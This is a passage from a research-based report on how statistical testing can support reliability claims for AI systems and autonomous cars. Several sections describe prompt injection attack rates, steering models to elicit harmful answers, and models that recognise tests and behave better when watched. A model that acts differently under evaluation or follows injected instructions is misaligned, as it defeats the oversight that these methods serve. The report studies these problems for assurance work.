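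The paper proposes hiding the scores from the agent and telling it only whether a change was accepted. The test also becomes stricter as the number of possible histories of acceptances and rejections grows. By the paper's formula, with a 5% risk of any false acceptance and eight candidates per round, the smallest improvement the test can detect in round 100, after three acceptances, is about 2.2 times as large as in round one. Detecting an improvement as small as the round-one minimum would then take about five times as many examples. The method accepted no useless changes in 30 runs, but the researchers tried it only on this one small task.

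### Change plans agreed in advance

Regulators also have to decide when a changed product needs a new assessment. Littlewood and colleagues describe a simplified approval process at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which requires a new medical device to be "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. French railway law requires the system to be at least as safe after any change as it was before. The researchers had found no formal definition of such claims of equivalence, so it is unclear how confident an assessor must be.

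The FDA now lets manufacturers of medical devices that use AI agree on future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Vecchione explains in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that the plan should describe the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. According to Ropes & Gray (2024), a manufacturer can then make the changes the FDA authorised with the original application without submitting a new one. The agency first issued final guidance in December 2024. National Law Review dates the current version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), to 18 August 2025.

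Such a plan shortens the release cycle by removing the wait for a new application, but the manufacturer still has to validate each change. The plan also prevents the manufacturer from choosing a convenient test after seeing the results.

How much protection a testing plan gives depends partly on how many cases it tests. Suppose a company plans to retrain its X-ray software every year and compare the old and new versions on 5,000 fresh images. If the two versions disagree on 10% of the images, the comparison can reliably detect a drop in accuracy of about 1.3 percentage points. It would usually miss a drop of half a percentage point, which would mean 5,000 more wrong readings per million patients.

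## Can the same assurance be had with fewer tests?

A random test of a reliable system nearly always succeeds, so the team learns very little from it. This is true of most of the 300,000 tests that support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 100,000. A team that knows where failures tend to occur, how a task divides into stages, or what the software around a model can't do may need far fewer tests. But the team then relies on that knowledge, and the tests don't always reveal mistakes in it.

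### Importance sampling

Importance sampling means testing failure-prone cases more often than they occur in real use, then reweighting the results to estimate the true failure rate. Suppose 1% of the requests to an agent involve deleting files, and the agent fails on 1% of those and never on anything else. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000, so 10,000 ordinary tests produce one failure on average.

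If deletion requests make up half of the team's tests, the same 10,000 tests produce about 50 failures. Deletion requests are then 50 times as common in the tests as in real use, so each failure counts as one-fiftieth of a failure. The weighted total is 1, and the estimate is again 1 in 10,000, but it rests on 50 failures instead of one. This reduces its typical error from 100% to about 14%. Ordinary testing would take 500,000 tests to reach the same error.

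In general, let P(x) be the frequency of input x in real use and Q(x) its frequency in the tests. The estimated failure rate from n tests is

(1/n) · Σ f(x)·P(x)/Q(x),

where f(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it doesn't. Averaged over many test series, this gives the right answer as long as the team sometimes tests every input that can fail. A single series can still be far off, because inputs that the team tests too rarely get large weights. If 99% of the tests were deletion requests, a failure on any other request would count 99 times.

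For this reason, testers usually keep drawing part of the tests from ordinary use. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* explains the procedure with a car that must brake when the car ahead does. A statistical model uses earlier simulations to estimate which distances and speeds are near the boundary between safe and unsafe, and the testers run more simulations there. They then mix these runs with runs from normal driving and reweight the results. In simulations of automatic cruise control and of a drone that had to stay within a height range, this gave less variable estimates and tighter upper bounds than ordinary random testing. The bounds hold only if the simulator resembles the real system and the testers know how often each situation occurs.

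### The cross-entropy method

Importance sampling works well only if the team has a good idea of where the failures are. The cross-entropy method works this out from failures that have already occurred. In May 2026, *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* applied it to school mathematics problems, written as nine templates with blanks for names and numbers. Each template yielded about 100,000 problems with known answers. The method has six steps:

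1. Give every possible value of each blank the same probability, and draw a sample of problems.
2. Run the model and collect the problems it gets wrong.
3. For each blank, calculate how often each value appears among the failures, using the weights P/Q to undo any earlier shift in sampling.
4. Move the sampling probabilities a tenth of the way towards those frequencies.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new samples, for ten rounds in all.
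6. Mix in 10% to 50% of ordinary samples, test again and reweight the results.

If a blank has 20 possible values and one of them accounts for 82% of the failures, ten rounds raise that value's share of the tests from 5% to about 55%.

The researchers tested three fairly small models and found that failures clustered strongly around particular values. On a problem about coloured juggling balls, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. On a problem about mixing sugar and water, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures involved one cup of water, which the model needlessly converted into 16 teaspoons. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite kept getting 35 × 43 wrong, and 81% of its failures on that problem template involved the number 35.

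The method's best result was with the Gemini model, where it reached the same precision as ordinary sampling with 156 times fewer test problems. In the other combinations of model and template, the saving ranged from nothing to about 17-fold. The 156-fold saving also required the model to answer each problem 16 times and give its most common answer. With four answers per problem, the saving on the same template almost vanished. Taking the most common answer removes random slips and leaves the errors the model makes consistently, which are the ones that cluster.

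The method needs failures to start from, because a round without any leaves the sampling probabilities unchanged. With a failure rate of 1 in a million and 100,000 problems per round, there is a 37% chance that all ten rounds produce no failures. Some models never failed on certain templates, and for these the researchers could only give the same kind of upper bound as an ordinary zero-failure test. Their precise estimates were for failure rates of roughly 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, which are higher than the 1 in 100,000 implied by the "five nines" in the paper's title.

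A missed cluster is more dangerous, because the result can look precise and still be wrong. Suppose a model has a well-known weakness and also fails on another kind of input that makes up 1 in 100,000 of real use. The team runs 20,000 final tests, of which 10% come from ordinary use and the rest target the known weakness. The chance that any test hits the other kind is only about 2%, so the estimate usually leaves it out. If a test does hit it, that one failure counts ten times, and the estimate overstates how much those inputs add to the failure rate by a factor of 50. Only the 2,000 ordinary tests protect against unknown clusters, and if none of them fails, the team can conclude only that such clusters cause failures in less than about 1 in 700 uses.

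Templates also make the problem unusually easy because they list every possible input and its frequency. Open-ended requests to a chatbot have no such list. A team can sort them into types and test the riskier types more often, as in the example with deletion requests, but it has to think of the types first.

### Rare answers to the same request

A model can refuse a harmful request many times and then comply. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

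To measure such rare answers with fewer samples, they made a second version of each model that was more likely to comply. This took no retraining, only adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal activations as it ran. They then sampled answers from the altered model and weighted each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model gives a harmful answer with probability 1 in 10 and the original with probability 1 in 10,000, it counts as one-thousandth of an answer.

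The technique matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000. It requires access to the model's internal activations, so outsiders can't use it on a model they can only query. The measured rate also applies only to one wording of one request, and Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes in wording could shift it by several orders of magnitude.

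### Splitting a rare event into stages

Testers can also split a rare event into a series of more common ones, each of which is easy to measure. If 10% of answers are long, 10% of the long ones are very long, and 10% of the very long ones never seem to end, then 1 in 1,000 answers never seems to end.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use this idea in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to measure how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. They score the answers to a first set of prompts and keep the share of prompts with the worst answers. Then they make small random changes to those prompts, keep only the changed prompts whose answers are still at least as bad, and again select the worst share of this new set. If a tenth of the prompts is kept in each of three rounds and a fifth of the final set crosses the limit, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.2,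 or 1 in 5,000.

With 100 independent tests in each of four stages, and a one-in-ten chance at each stage, the combined estimate of a 1-in-10,000 rate would have a typical error of about 60%. Ordinary testing would need about 28,000 tests, rather than 400, to reach the same precision. In practice, the changed prompts resemble the ones they came from, so the saving is smaller.

Eshra and colleagues found severe behaviour in all 12 models they tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. Their prompts are randomly generated strings of tokens, so the rates can be used to compare models under the same conditions but not to predict failures in real use. The method also needs a graded measure of severity, such as the length of an answer. An agent may delete a database without any milder misbehaviour that would show it was close to doing so.

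Long tasks already come in stages, and testers can start an agent at each stage from a prepared state. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate what such tests can prove about dangerous tasks, where the agent's success is the critical failure. Their example uses published tests of two early Gemini models on a four-stage task. Each model made ten attempts at each stage and failed all 40.

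At 97.5% confidence, the success rate at each stage in this record is at most 8.8%. The chance of passing all four stages in a row is then at most 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600. Showing this directly would take about 61,000 complete attempts without a success.

In real use the agent may try repeatedly, so Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues ask how many attempts at individual stages it could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row. A simple estimate puts the limit at 169 attempts, because they contain 166 places where such a run could begin, and 166 times 1 in 16,600 is 1%. A more exact calculation by computer raises the limit to 185. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, any four successes will do, and the same 40 tests support a limit of only ten attempts, which contain 210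 different sets of four.

The calculation assumes that there is no other route to the goal and that the agent is never more likely to pass a stage in real use than from the prepared state, whatever happened before. The tests check neither assumption. If some hidden factor, such as a good initial plan, makes the agent pass either all four stages or none, a success rate of 8.8% per stage gives it an 8.8% chance of completing the task in one run, instead of 0.006%. The paper also cites earlier work in which estimates from separate stages understated how often agents completed whole tasks.

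### Combining proof with testing

For some software, mathematical proof can replace most of the tests. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) gives the example of a safety monitor that handles small input values simply and large ones in a more complicated way. Small values make up 99.43% of real use, and an automatic prover can show that the monitor handles all of them correctly, so only the remaining 0.57% needs testing.

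If the proof covers all but a share w of real use, the overall failure rate is w times the failure rate in that remainder. To show at 95% confidence that the overall rate is below τ, the team needs about

n = 3w/τ

tests without a failure, all drawn from the remainder. For a target of 1 failure in a billion runs, w = 1/1,000 reduces the number of tests from 3 billion to 3 million. With w = 1 in a million, 3,000 tests are enough. If w is no larger than τ, no tests are necessary.

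Ray and Thakkar built a tool that divides its effort between proof and sampling, and tried it on 126 small programs from a software verification contest. It found the exact failure rate for 59 of them, which sampling alone can't do. But on 62 of the programs, plain sampling gave better results for the same number of runs. Proof is most useful when failures are rare and confined to a small part of the input space. The tool works on ordinary programs that always give the same output for the same integer inputs, and the team using it has to know how often each input occurs.

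Neural networks are much harder to prove things about. For small ones, researchers can sometimes prove that no slight change to a given input, such as making an image a little brighter, will alter its classification. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) explains that these methods don't scale to modern language models and that their guarantees become too loose to be useful. The methods also need a model's parameters, which outsiders don't have for the leading commercial models. Even with unlimited computing power, someone would have to define mathematically what counts as a harmful or misleading answer. Certification of language models therefore relies on statistics.

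Proof can still replace part of the sampling. Chaudhary and colleagues used a program that calculates guaranteed limits on how likely a model is to reveal private information in response to a given prompt. The limits account for every answer the model could give, so the team only has to sample the prompts. For Qwen-3 4B and a set of prompts designed to extract email addresses, they concluded with 95% confidence that the model would reveal private email information at least 24% of the time.

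Developers can also prove properties of the ordinary software around a model. Suppose a proof shows that an access check blocks every file deletion the user hasn't confirmed, whatever the model outputs. Wrongful deletions can then occur only in tasks where a user confirms a deletion. If that happens in 1 task in 1,000, the formula's w is 1/1,000 for this kind of failure. The proof remains valid when the developer retrains the model, but w may rise if the new version requests more deletions. The proof also doesn't cover other failures, such as false statements in the agent's report.

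### Forecasting rare behaviour

Importance sampling produces failures, which can be dangerous if they are severe. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, an Anthropic study, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead forecast rare behaviour from tests in which it may never appear. For each prompt, they calculate the probability that the model gives a specific harmful answer. This shows how close the model came to failing, even if it refused.

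They then look at how p rises among the worst prompts. In many cases, −ln(p) shrinks by a constant factor each time the prompts become ten times rarer. On a suitable scale this is a straight line, which the researchers fit to the ten worst prompts and extend. Suppose the factor is 0.75:

| Prompts as bad as this | Probability of the harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 1 in 100 million |
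| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 32,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 2,400 |

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 prompts for each. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the probability for the worst prompt among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of sample sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

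A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it may be enough to tell whether a problem is likely to appear at all. The tests covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale, while a popular model may receive billions of requests. The small and large sets of prompts also came from the same source.

The method can seriously underestimate risk. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) later tested it on real user prompts that had been marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

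Such errors can arise when the sample lacks a rare kind of input, which is the same problem as a missed cluster in importance sampling. In another of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, users tried to make a model reveal a password, and specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A sample of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing no such attack, while a set of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. The line through the ordinary prompts contains no information about the attacks, so extending it doesn't help.

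Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model until the forecast becomes accurate. This reduced the squared error about 60-fold in the password experiment, but only about threefold on the toxic prompts, where they used a version that changed the model less. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters. The training requires a large set of prompts that includes the rare kinds.

Better measurements can also improve the forecasts. Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of one exact sentence, but a model can word the same dangerous instructions in many ways. Angell and colleagues instead estimated the probability of any harmful answer, and found they could predict both the average and the worst risk on new requests. Their method accounts for different wordings of an answer, but not for kinds of request that never appear in the sample.

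### When an AI model scores the tests

Fewer tests also mean fewer answers to score, but large test series still depend on an AI model as a judge. Suppose the judge catches a share d of the failures and wrongly marks a share b of the good answers as failures. If the true failure rate is r, the judge reports

d·r + b·(1 − r).

With r = 1 in 10,000, d = 90% and b = 1 in 1,000, the judge's measured rate is about 11 times the true rate, almost entirely because of false alarms.

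*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, January 2026) describes a correction. People label a small set of answers that the judge also scores, and the team estimates d and b by comparing the two. The judge then scores a much larger set. The team converts its limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the rate the judge reports, then lowers that limit to allow for uncertainty in d, b and the reported rate.

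Suppose a team wants to show that a model fails less than 25% of the time. It has 100 human-labelled answers, 20 of them failures, which give estimates of d = 90% and b = 10%. A true failure rate of 25% would then give a reported rate of 30%. With 10,000 answers scored by the judge, the margin at 95% confidence is about 5 percentage points, so the model passes if the reported rate is below 25%, which corresponds to a true rate of about 18.7%. Using only the 100 human labels, the model's failure rate would have to be below about 17.9%. The judge helps only a little because most of the uncertainty comes from the small labelled set, and scoring more answers automatically can't remove it.

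Rare failures are a much harder case. Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when the judge does better than the human labels alone. If failures are rare and the true rate is close to the limit, it reduces to roughly

b < d·(2d − 1)·r.

A judge that catches 90% of failures must then have a false alarm rate below 0.72 times the failure rate. If 1 answer in 10,000 is a failure, the judge can wrongly mark at most about 7 good answers in 100,000 as failures. A judge that catches half the failures or fewer doesn't help, however many answers it scores. Feng and colleagues also warn that their approximations may lose precision when failures are rare. Their experiments used toxic comments and unsafe answers, where failure rates were far higher than for critical failures.

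When failures are rare, it is usually better to have people check every answer that the judge marks as a failure. In 300,000 tests with a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, this takes about five hours, compared with 5,000 hours to check every answer. After that, only the failures that the judge missed can distort the result.

To find out how many failures the judge misses, the team needs a collection of known failures, which importance sampling can supply. If the judge catches 95 out of 100, the team can be 95% confident that it catches at least about 90% of failures of that kind. The team then needs about 333,000 tests with zero failures instead of 300,000. But the known failures have to resemble those that occur in real use, and people have to find them without the judge's help. Otherwise the collection will leave out the failures that the judge can't recognise.

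## Do test results hold once the system is in use?

Test results support a claim about real use only if the tests come from the operational distribution, which is the mix of situations the system meets in use and how often each occurs. Wiesbrock (2026) illustrates this in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* with software that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there would be 90.7%. A company that had promised 90% would pass the first test and fail the second. Reweighting the results to match the real proportion of cats and dogs would correct both figures, but it could not account for an animal that neither tester had included.

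### How a rare situation can dominate the failure rate

The overall failure rate is a weighted sum. If a situation makes up a share s of real use and the system fails in it with probability p, that situation adds s·p to the total.

Suppose a self-driving car fails on one in a million ordinary trips, but on one in ten trips that include a flooded street. One trip in 1,000 includes a flooded street. A million trips would therefore include about 1 failure on ordinary trips and 100 on flooded ones, so the real failure rate is about 1 in 10,000. A team that tests 300,000 ordinary trips has a 74% chance of seeing no failures. If it sees none, it would conclude that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, but the real rate is ten times that. If the team had instead drawn 300,000 trips at random from real use, about 300 would have included a flooded street, and the car would have failed on about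 30 of those.

In this example, making the car perfect on ordinary trips would prevent only 1% of failures. If floods became twice as common, the failure rate would almost double without any change to the software. Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May 2026 because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

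### Modelling real conditions

Engineers usually start from an operational design domain, a description of the conditions they designed the system for. For a driverless taxi, this might be city streets without snow. The description covers which situations can occur but not how often, so the engineers still need to add their frequencies.

Estimating the frequency of every combination of conditions is impractical, because twenty properties with five possible values each have about 95 trillion combinations. Wiesbrock proposes a shortcut and demonstrates it on driverless trains. Engineers list conditions such as the weather and things that can appear on or near the track, such as signals, road crossings and people. They separately estimate how often each value occurs, then describe how some properties depend on others, for example that summer is warmer than winter. An algorithm combines this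 information into a probability for every situation. The team can then use these probabilities to draw test cases in realistic proportions or to reweight the results of older tests.

The result is only as accurate as the estimates, and it goes out of date as roads and weather change. Chatbot developers can sample from real conversations instead, but a new version may attract new kinds of requests.

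### Scenario-based testing

Developers of self-driving cars use scenario-based testing so that they don't have to wait for rare situations to occur on the road. They design difficult situations, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, and run many variations of each, often in simulation. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that this practice has no sound rule for when to stop testing and no way to estimate the risk that remains.

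A self-driving car can meet too many combinations of speed, position and weather to test them all, so developers may stop once they have covered a chosen share. But that share depends on how finely they divide a quantity such as speed, and nobody can convert it into a crash rate per mile, even when the developers have covered every combination on their list.

Finding more faults doesn't necessarily make a car much safer either. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Repairing 100 such faults prevents about one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as repairing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

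Designed scenarios can find an important fault sooner than random driving, or later, depending on where the fault lies. Suppose a fault affects 1 in 10,000 situations in real driving, all of one type, and the team has time for 1,000 tests. If it draws them at random from real driving, it has a 9.5% chance of finding the fault. If it divides them equally among 20 types of scenario, its chance depends on how common the faulty type is:

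| Share of real driving made up by the faulty type | Chance of finding the fault with 50 tests of each type | Chance with 1,000 random tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 64% | 9.5% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 1% | 9.5% |

Scenario tests are therefore better at finding faults in rare types of situation. But as with importance sampling, the team has to think of each type first, and it can estimate the remaining risk only if it knows how common each type and its variations are.

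Simulation adds its own error. In an example with invented numbers, Zhao and colleagues run 500 situations on the road and 2,000 in a simulator. They record 17 near misses on the road (3.4%) and 45 in the simulator (2.25%). They accept the simulator only if they can be 95% confident that the two rates are within two percentage points of each other. The confidence is 83%, and doubling the number of simulated runs raises it only to 91%. The simulator meets the requirement after they improve it.

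A further 50,000 simulated runs put the simulator's near-miss rate between 2.7% and 3.0%. But the simulator's rate is allowed to differ from the real one by two percentage points, so the real rate could be anywhere from 0.7% to 5.0%. The 500 road tests alone give a range of 1.8% to 5.0%, so the extra simulation doesn't lower the upper limit. For critical failures, which have to be far rarer than 1 in 100, a simulator would have to match reality much more closely.

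### Asking the same question again

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, April 2026) tested whether prompts that look safe after a few answers still look safe after many. It used about 225 prompts, covering many categories of risk, on four small or fairly old models, including GPT-4o. When each model answered each prompt three times at temperature 0, 81.7% of the model-prompt pairs produced no failures.

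Broadwater then collected 100 answers to each prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. Models now failed some of the time on many prompts that had looked safe, and the failure rates of models with similar benchmark scores differed up to twofold. For most prompts, the estimates settled only after about 20 to 50 answers. Some prompts produced both refusals and harmful answers even at temperature 0, where a model should in theory always give the same answer.

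The paper concludes that testing each prompt only a few times underestimates the failure rate. Strictly, this testing underestimates how many prompts can fail. Suppose each of 100 prompts leads to a harmful answer 5% of the time. One answer per prompt produces five failures on average, which is the right overall rate, but the other 95 prompts look safe. With 20 answers per prompt, about 64 prompts fail at least once. A team that wants to estimate the average failure rate in ordinary use therefore learns more from testing new prompts than from repeating old ones. Repeating prompts matters most when someone can keep trying until the model fails.

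In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document to take control of an AI agent that reads it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of such attacks in an internal test, up from 96.23%. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 100 tries would have a 19% chance of succeeding at least once, down from 98%. For some other attacks, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it resists all of a set number of attempts.

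### Models that recognise tests

Test results can also mislead if a model behaves better when it detects signs of a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) states that leading models often have evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use. The benchmark measures how reliably a model recognises tests and how easy each test is to recognise.

Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests as tests and never fails those, but fails on 1 in 1,000 of all other requests. Its failure rate in testing is then 1 in 10,000. A run of 3,000 tests without a failure would normally show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, but this model has a 74% chance of passing all 3,000. A team that knew the model recognised 90% of tests could compensate by running ten times as many. If the model recognises every test of a certain kind, no number of those tests will reveal the failure.

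Developers have begun to publish measurements of evaluation awareness, as Anthropic did in its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the findings, reports that in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, the model's internal activations indicated that it was silently considering whether it was being tested. Its comments about being tested were also about 30% more frequent than Claude Opus 4.6's. Anthropic attributed the increase more to additional refusals and changes in their wording than to a large change in the model's reasoning about tests.

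The problem was more serious with GPT-6 Astra in September. Transformer reports that the model said it was being tested much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, even though it writes down less of its reasoning, so it may have noticed tests more often than it mentioned them. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment." OpenAI also acknowledges that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

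Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites experiments in which altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed how often it complied with harmful requests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites studies that added or removed remarks about testing in a model's written reasoning. In one, this changed how often the model acted covertly, but in another it had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The paper also warns that counts of such remarks may be unreliable, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

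Further training doesn't seem to remove the problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared successive training stages of the open model Olmo. The model could already recognise tests after its initial training on text, and got better at it when developers trained it on example answers. The effect of altering its internal representation of being tested on its behaviour grew with each stage.

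Developers can try to make tests harder to recognise. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 programming tasks from its own internal use, and GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. These tasks resemble real work more closely than artificial test questions do, but a model may still detect the simulation.

### Gradual release as a test

If a developer first gives a new version to a small share of users, the requests are real and there is no artificial test for the system to recognise. Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million conversations a day and a new version receives a random 1% of them for 30 days, which gives 3 million trials. If the version fails critically once in a million conversations, the developer should expect three critical failures. By the zero-failure rule, a month with no critical failures shows with 95% confidence that the critical failure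 rate is below 1 in a million.

This assumes that the developer notices every failure. If it notices only a tenth of them, it expects to see 0.3 failures instead of three, and has a 74% chance of seeing none. A month with no observed failures then shows only that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. To show that it is below 1 in a million, the developer would have to continue for ten months or give the version to 10% of users. Some kinds of failure may go almost unnoticed. For example, when OpenAI tried its sycophantic update of GPT-4o on a small group of users, they seemed to like it.

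Starting with fewer users limits the damage from a very bad version, but it can also delay noticing a failure. If a system handles 10 million conversations a day and a new version fails once in 1,000, giving the version 1% of traffic would produce 100 failures on the first day. Giving it 0.01% would produce one a day, and a developer who notices only a tenth of failures would take ten days on average to notice the first.

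Real releases can move much faster than this. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations first and planned to extend it to paying ChatGPT users within days. A few days can produce many conversations, but selected organisations aren't a random sample of users, and some harms take longer to appear. OpenAI had at first restricted the model's use inside the company, with monitors that could alert people to stop a task.

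Gradual release can't show that a system is safe from failures that must never happen. In the example, three failures would occur during the trial itself if the rate were 1 in a million. Even a month without failures wouldn't be enough, because a rate just below 1 in a million would still mean up to ten failures a day once all users had the new version. That may be acceptable for a failure that someone can repair, such as deleting a file that has a backup, but not if one failure could help someone build a biological weapon. For failures that serious, developers need evidence from before the release and safeguards that work even when the model fails.

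### Waymo's safety record

Waymo has published the fullest record of evidence gathered in use. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five areas. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same places. For crashes in which anyone was injured, the rates per million miles were:

| Area | Miles driven by Waymo | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
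|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All areas | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo had about three crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the about 58 expected from human drivers over the same distance.

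The human rates come from local police records, which Waymo adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Waymo also raises the human rate for injury crashes because about 32% of them go unreported. Without that correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%.

Independent researchers reached a similar conclusion from less data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It reports 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the kind a person would typically report to the police. The reduction in reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was little data, the rate was 4% higher than for humans. The researchers had to judge from each description whether a person would have reported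 the crash. They also found the federal reporting system too weak to monitor a large expansion, partly because companies don't have to publish their mileage.

Other drivers cause many of the remaining crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. When Waymo's cars made mistakes, it was usually by being too cautious, such as stopping in the wrong place. Waymo's figures fit this pattern, with 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end ones.

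Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the average human driver is a weak standard, because the average includes old cars and distracted drivers. They suspect that much of the difference in accidents comes from automatic emergency braking. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that partly addresses this. Its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than all cars, and 90% fewer than cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

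A more serious limit is that the record combines many software versions. Waymo pools them because splitting the miles by version would make the results less certain. Suppose the newest version has driven 10 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 38 injury crashes over that distance, and a version that drives like the average Waymo would have about seven, so the difference would be clear. But human drivers would have had only about two crashes with serious injuries or deaths, so even a version no better than they are would have a 12% chance of having none. The overall record is therefore strong evidence about Waymo's development process, but weaker evidence about rare failures in its current software.

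There is even less evidence about deaths. RAND calculated that showing a human-level death rate would take 275 million miles without a death. Waymo's total is close to that, but at least one person has died in a crash involving its cars. Arizona Daily Star's *Data* describes how a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo in September 2025, fell and was then hit by another car. Even if Waymo's car did nothing wrong, the death counts in a comparison of all fatal crashes, which raises the distance needed to about 435 million miles. Both distances are rough guides because RAND used a national death rate, which covers different roads from Waymo's. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it has driven too few miles for a statistical comparison.

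The record also covers only the roads and weather Waymo's cars have driven in. Passengers' requests largely determine where the cars go, the five areas have little snow, and the published comparison leaves out freeways. On freeways, the cars had trouble with construction zones, which are rare in most driving. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025, stopped in May 2026 after cars drove into construction zones, and started again in July. CBS News adds that the company recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June because their software failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones.

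The repairs weren't enough. On 5 November, three Waymos entered another construction zone, and the next day one tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. California banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Waymo said the construction zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions. Those incidents would therefore not have appeared in its injury statistics even if the statistics had covered freeways.

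## What pace of progress do these numbers allow?

The release-cycle formula shows whether data, training or testing holds a developer back. As before, D and B are the days spent on data and on building a candidate, and f is the share of candidates that fail. If a team needs n tests and can run and judge v of them per day, testing takes n/v days, and the average release cycle is

(D + B + n/v) / (1 − f).

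As an illustration, suppose data and training take 30 days each, the team runs 3 million tests at 100,000 a day, and it rejects one candidate in four. Testing then takes another 30 days, so each attempt takes 90 days and each accepted version takes 90/0.75, or 120 days, on average. If none of the 3 million tests fails, the zero-failure rule would support an upper limit of one failure per million requests.

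A target ten times stricter takes 30 million tests, or 300 days of testing, and lengthens the release cycle to 480 days. With the original target, halving any one of the three stages shortens the cycle to 100 days. With the stricter target, halving the training time saves only 20 days, while doubling the number of tests per day saves 200 days.

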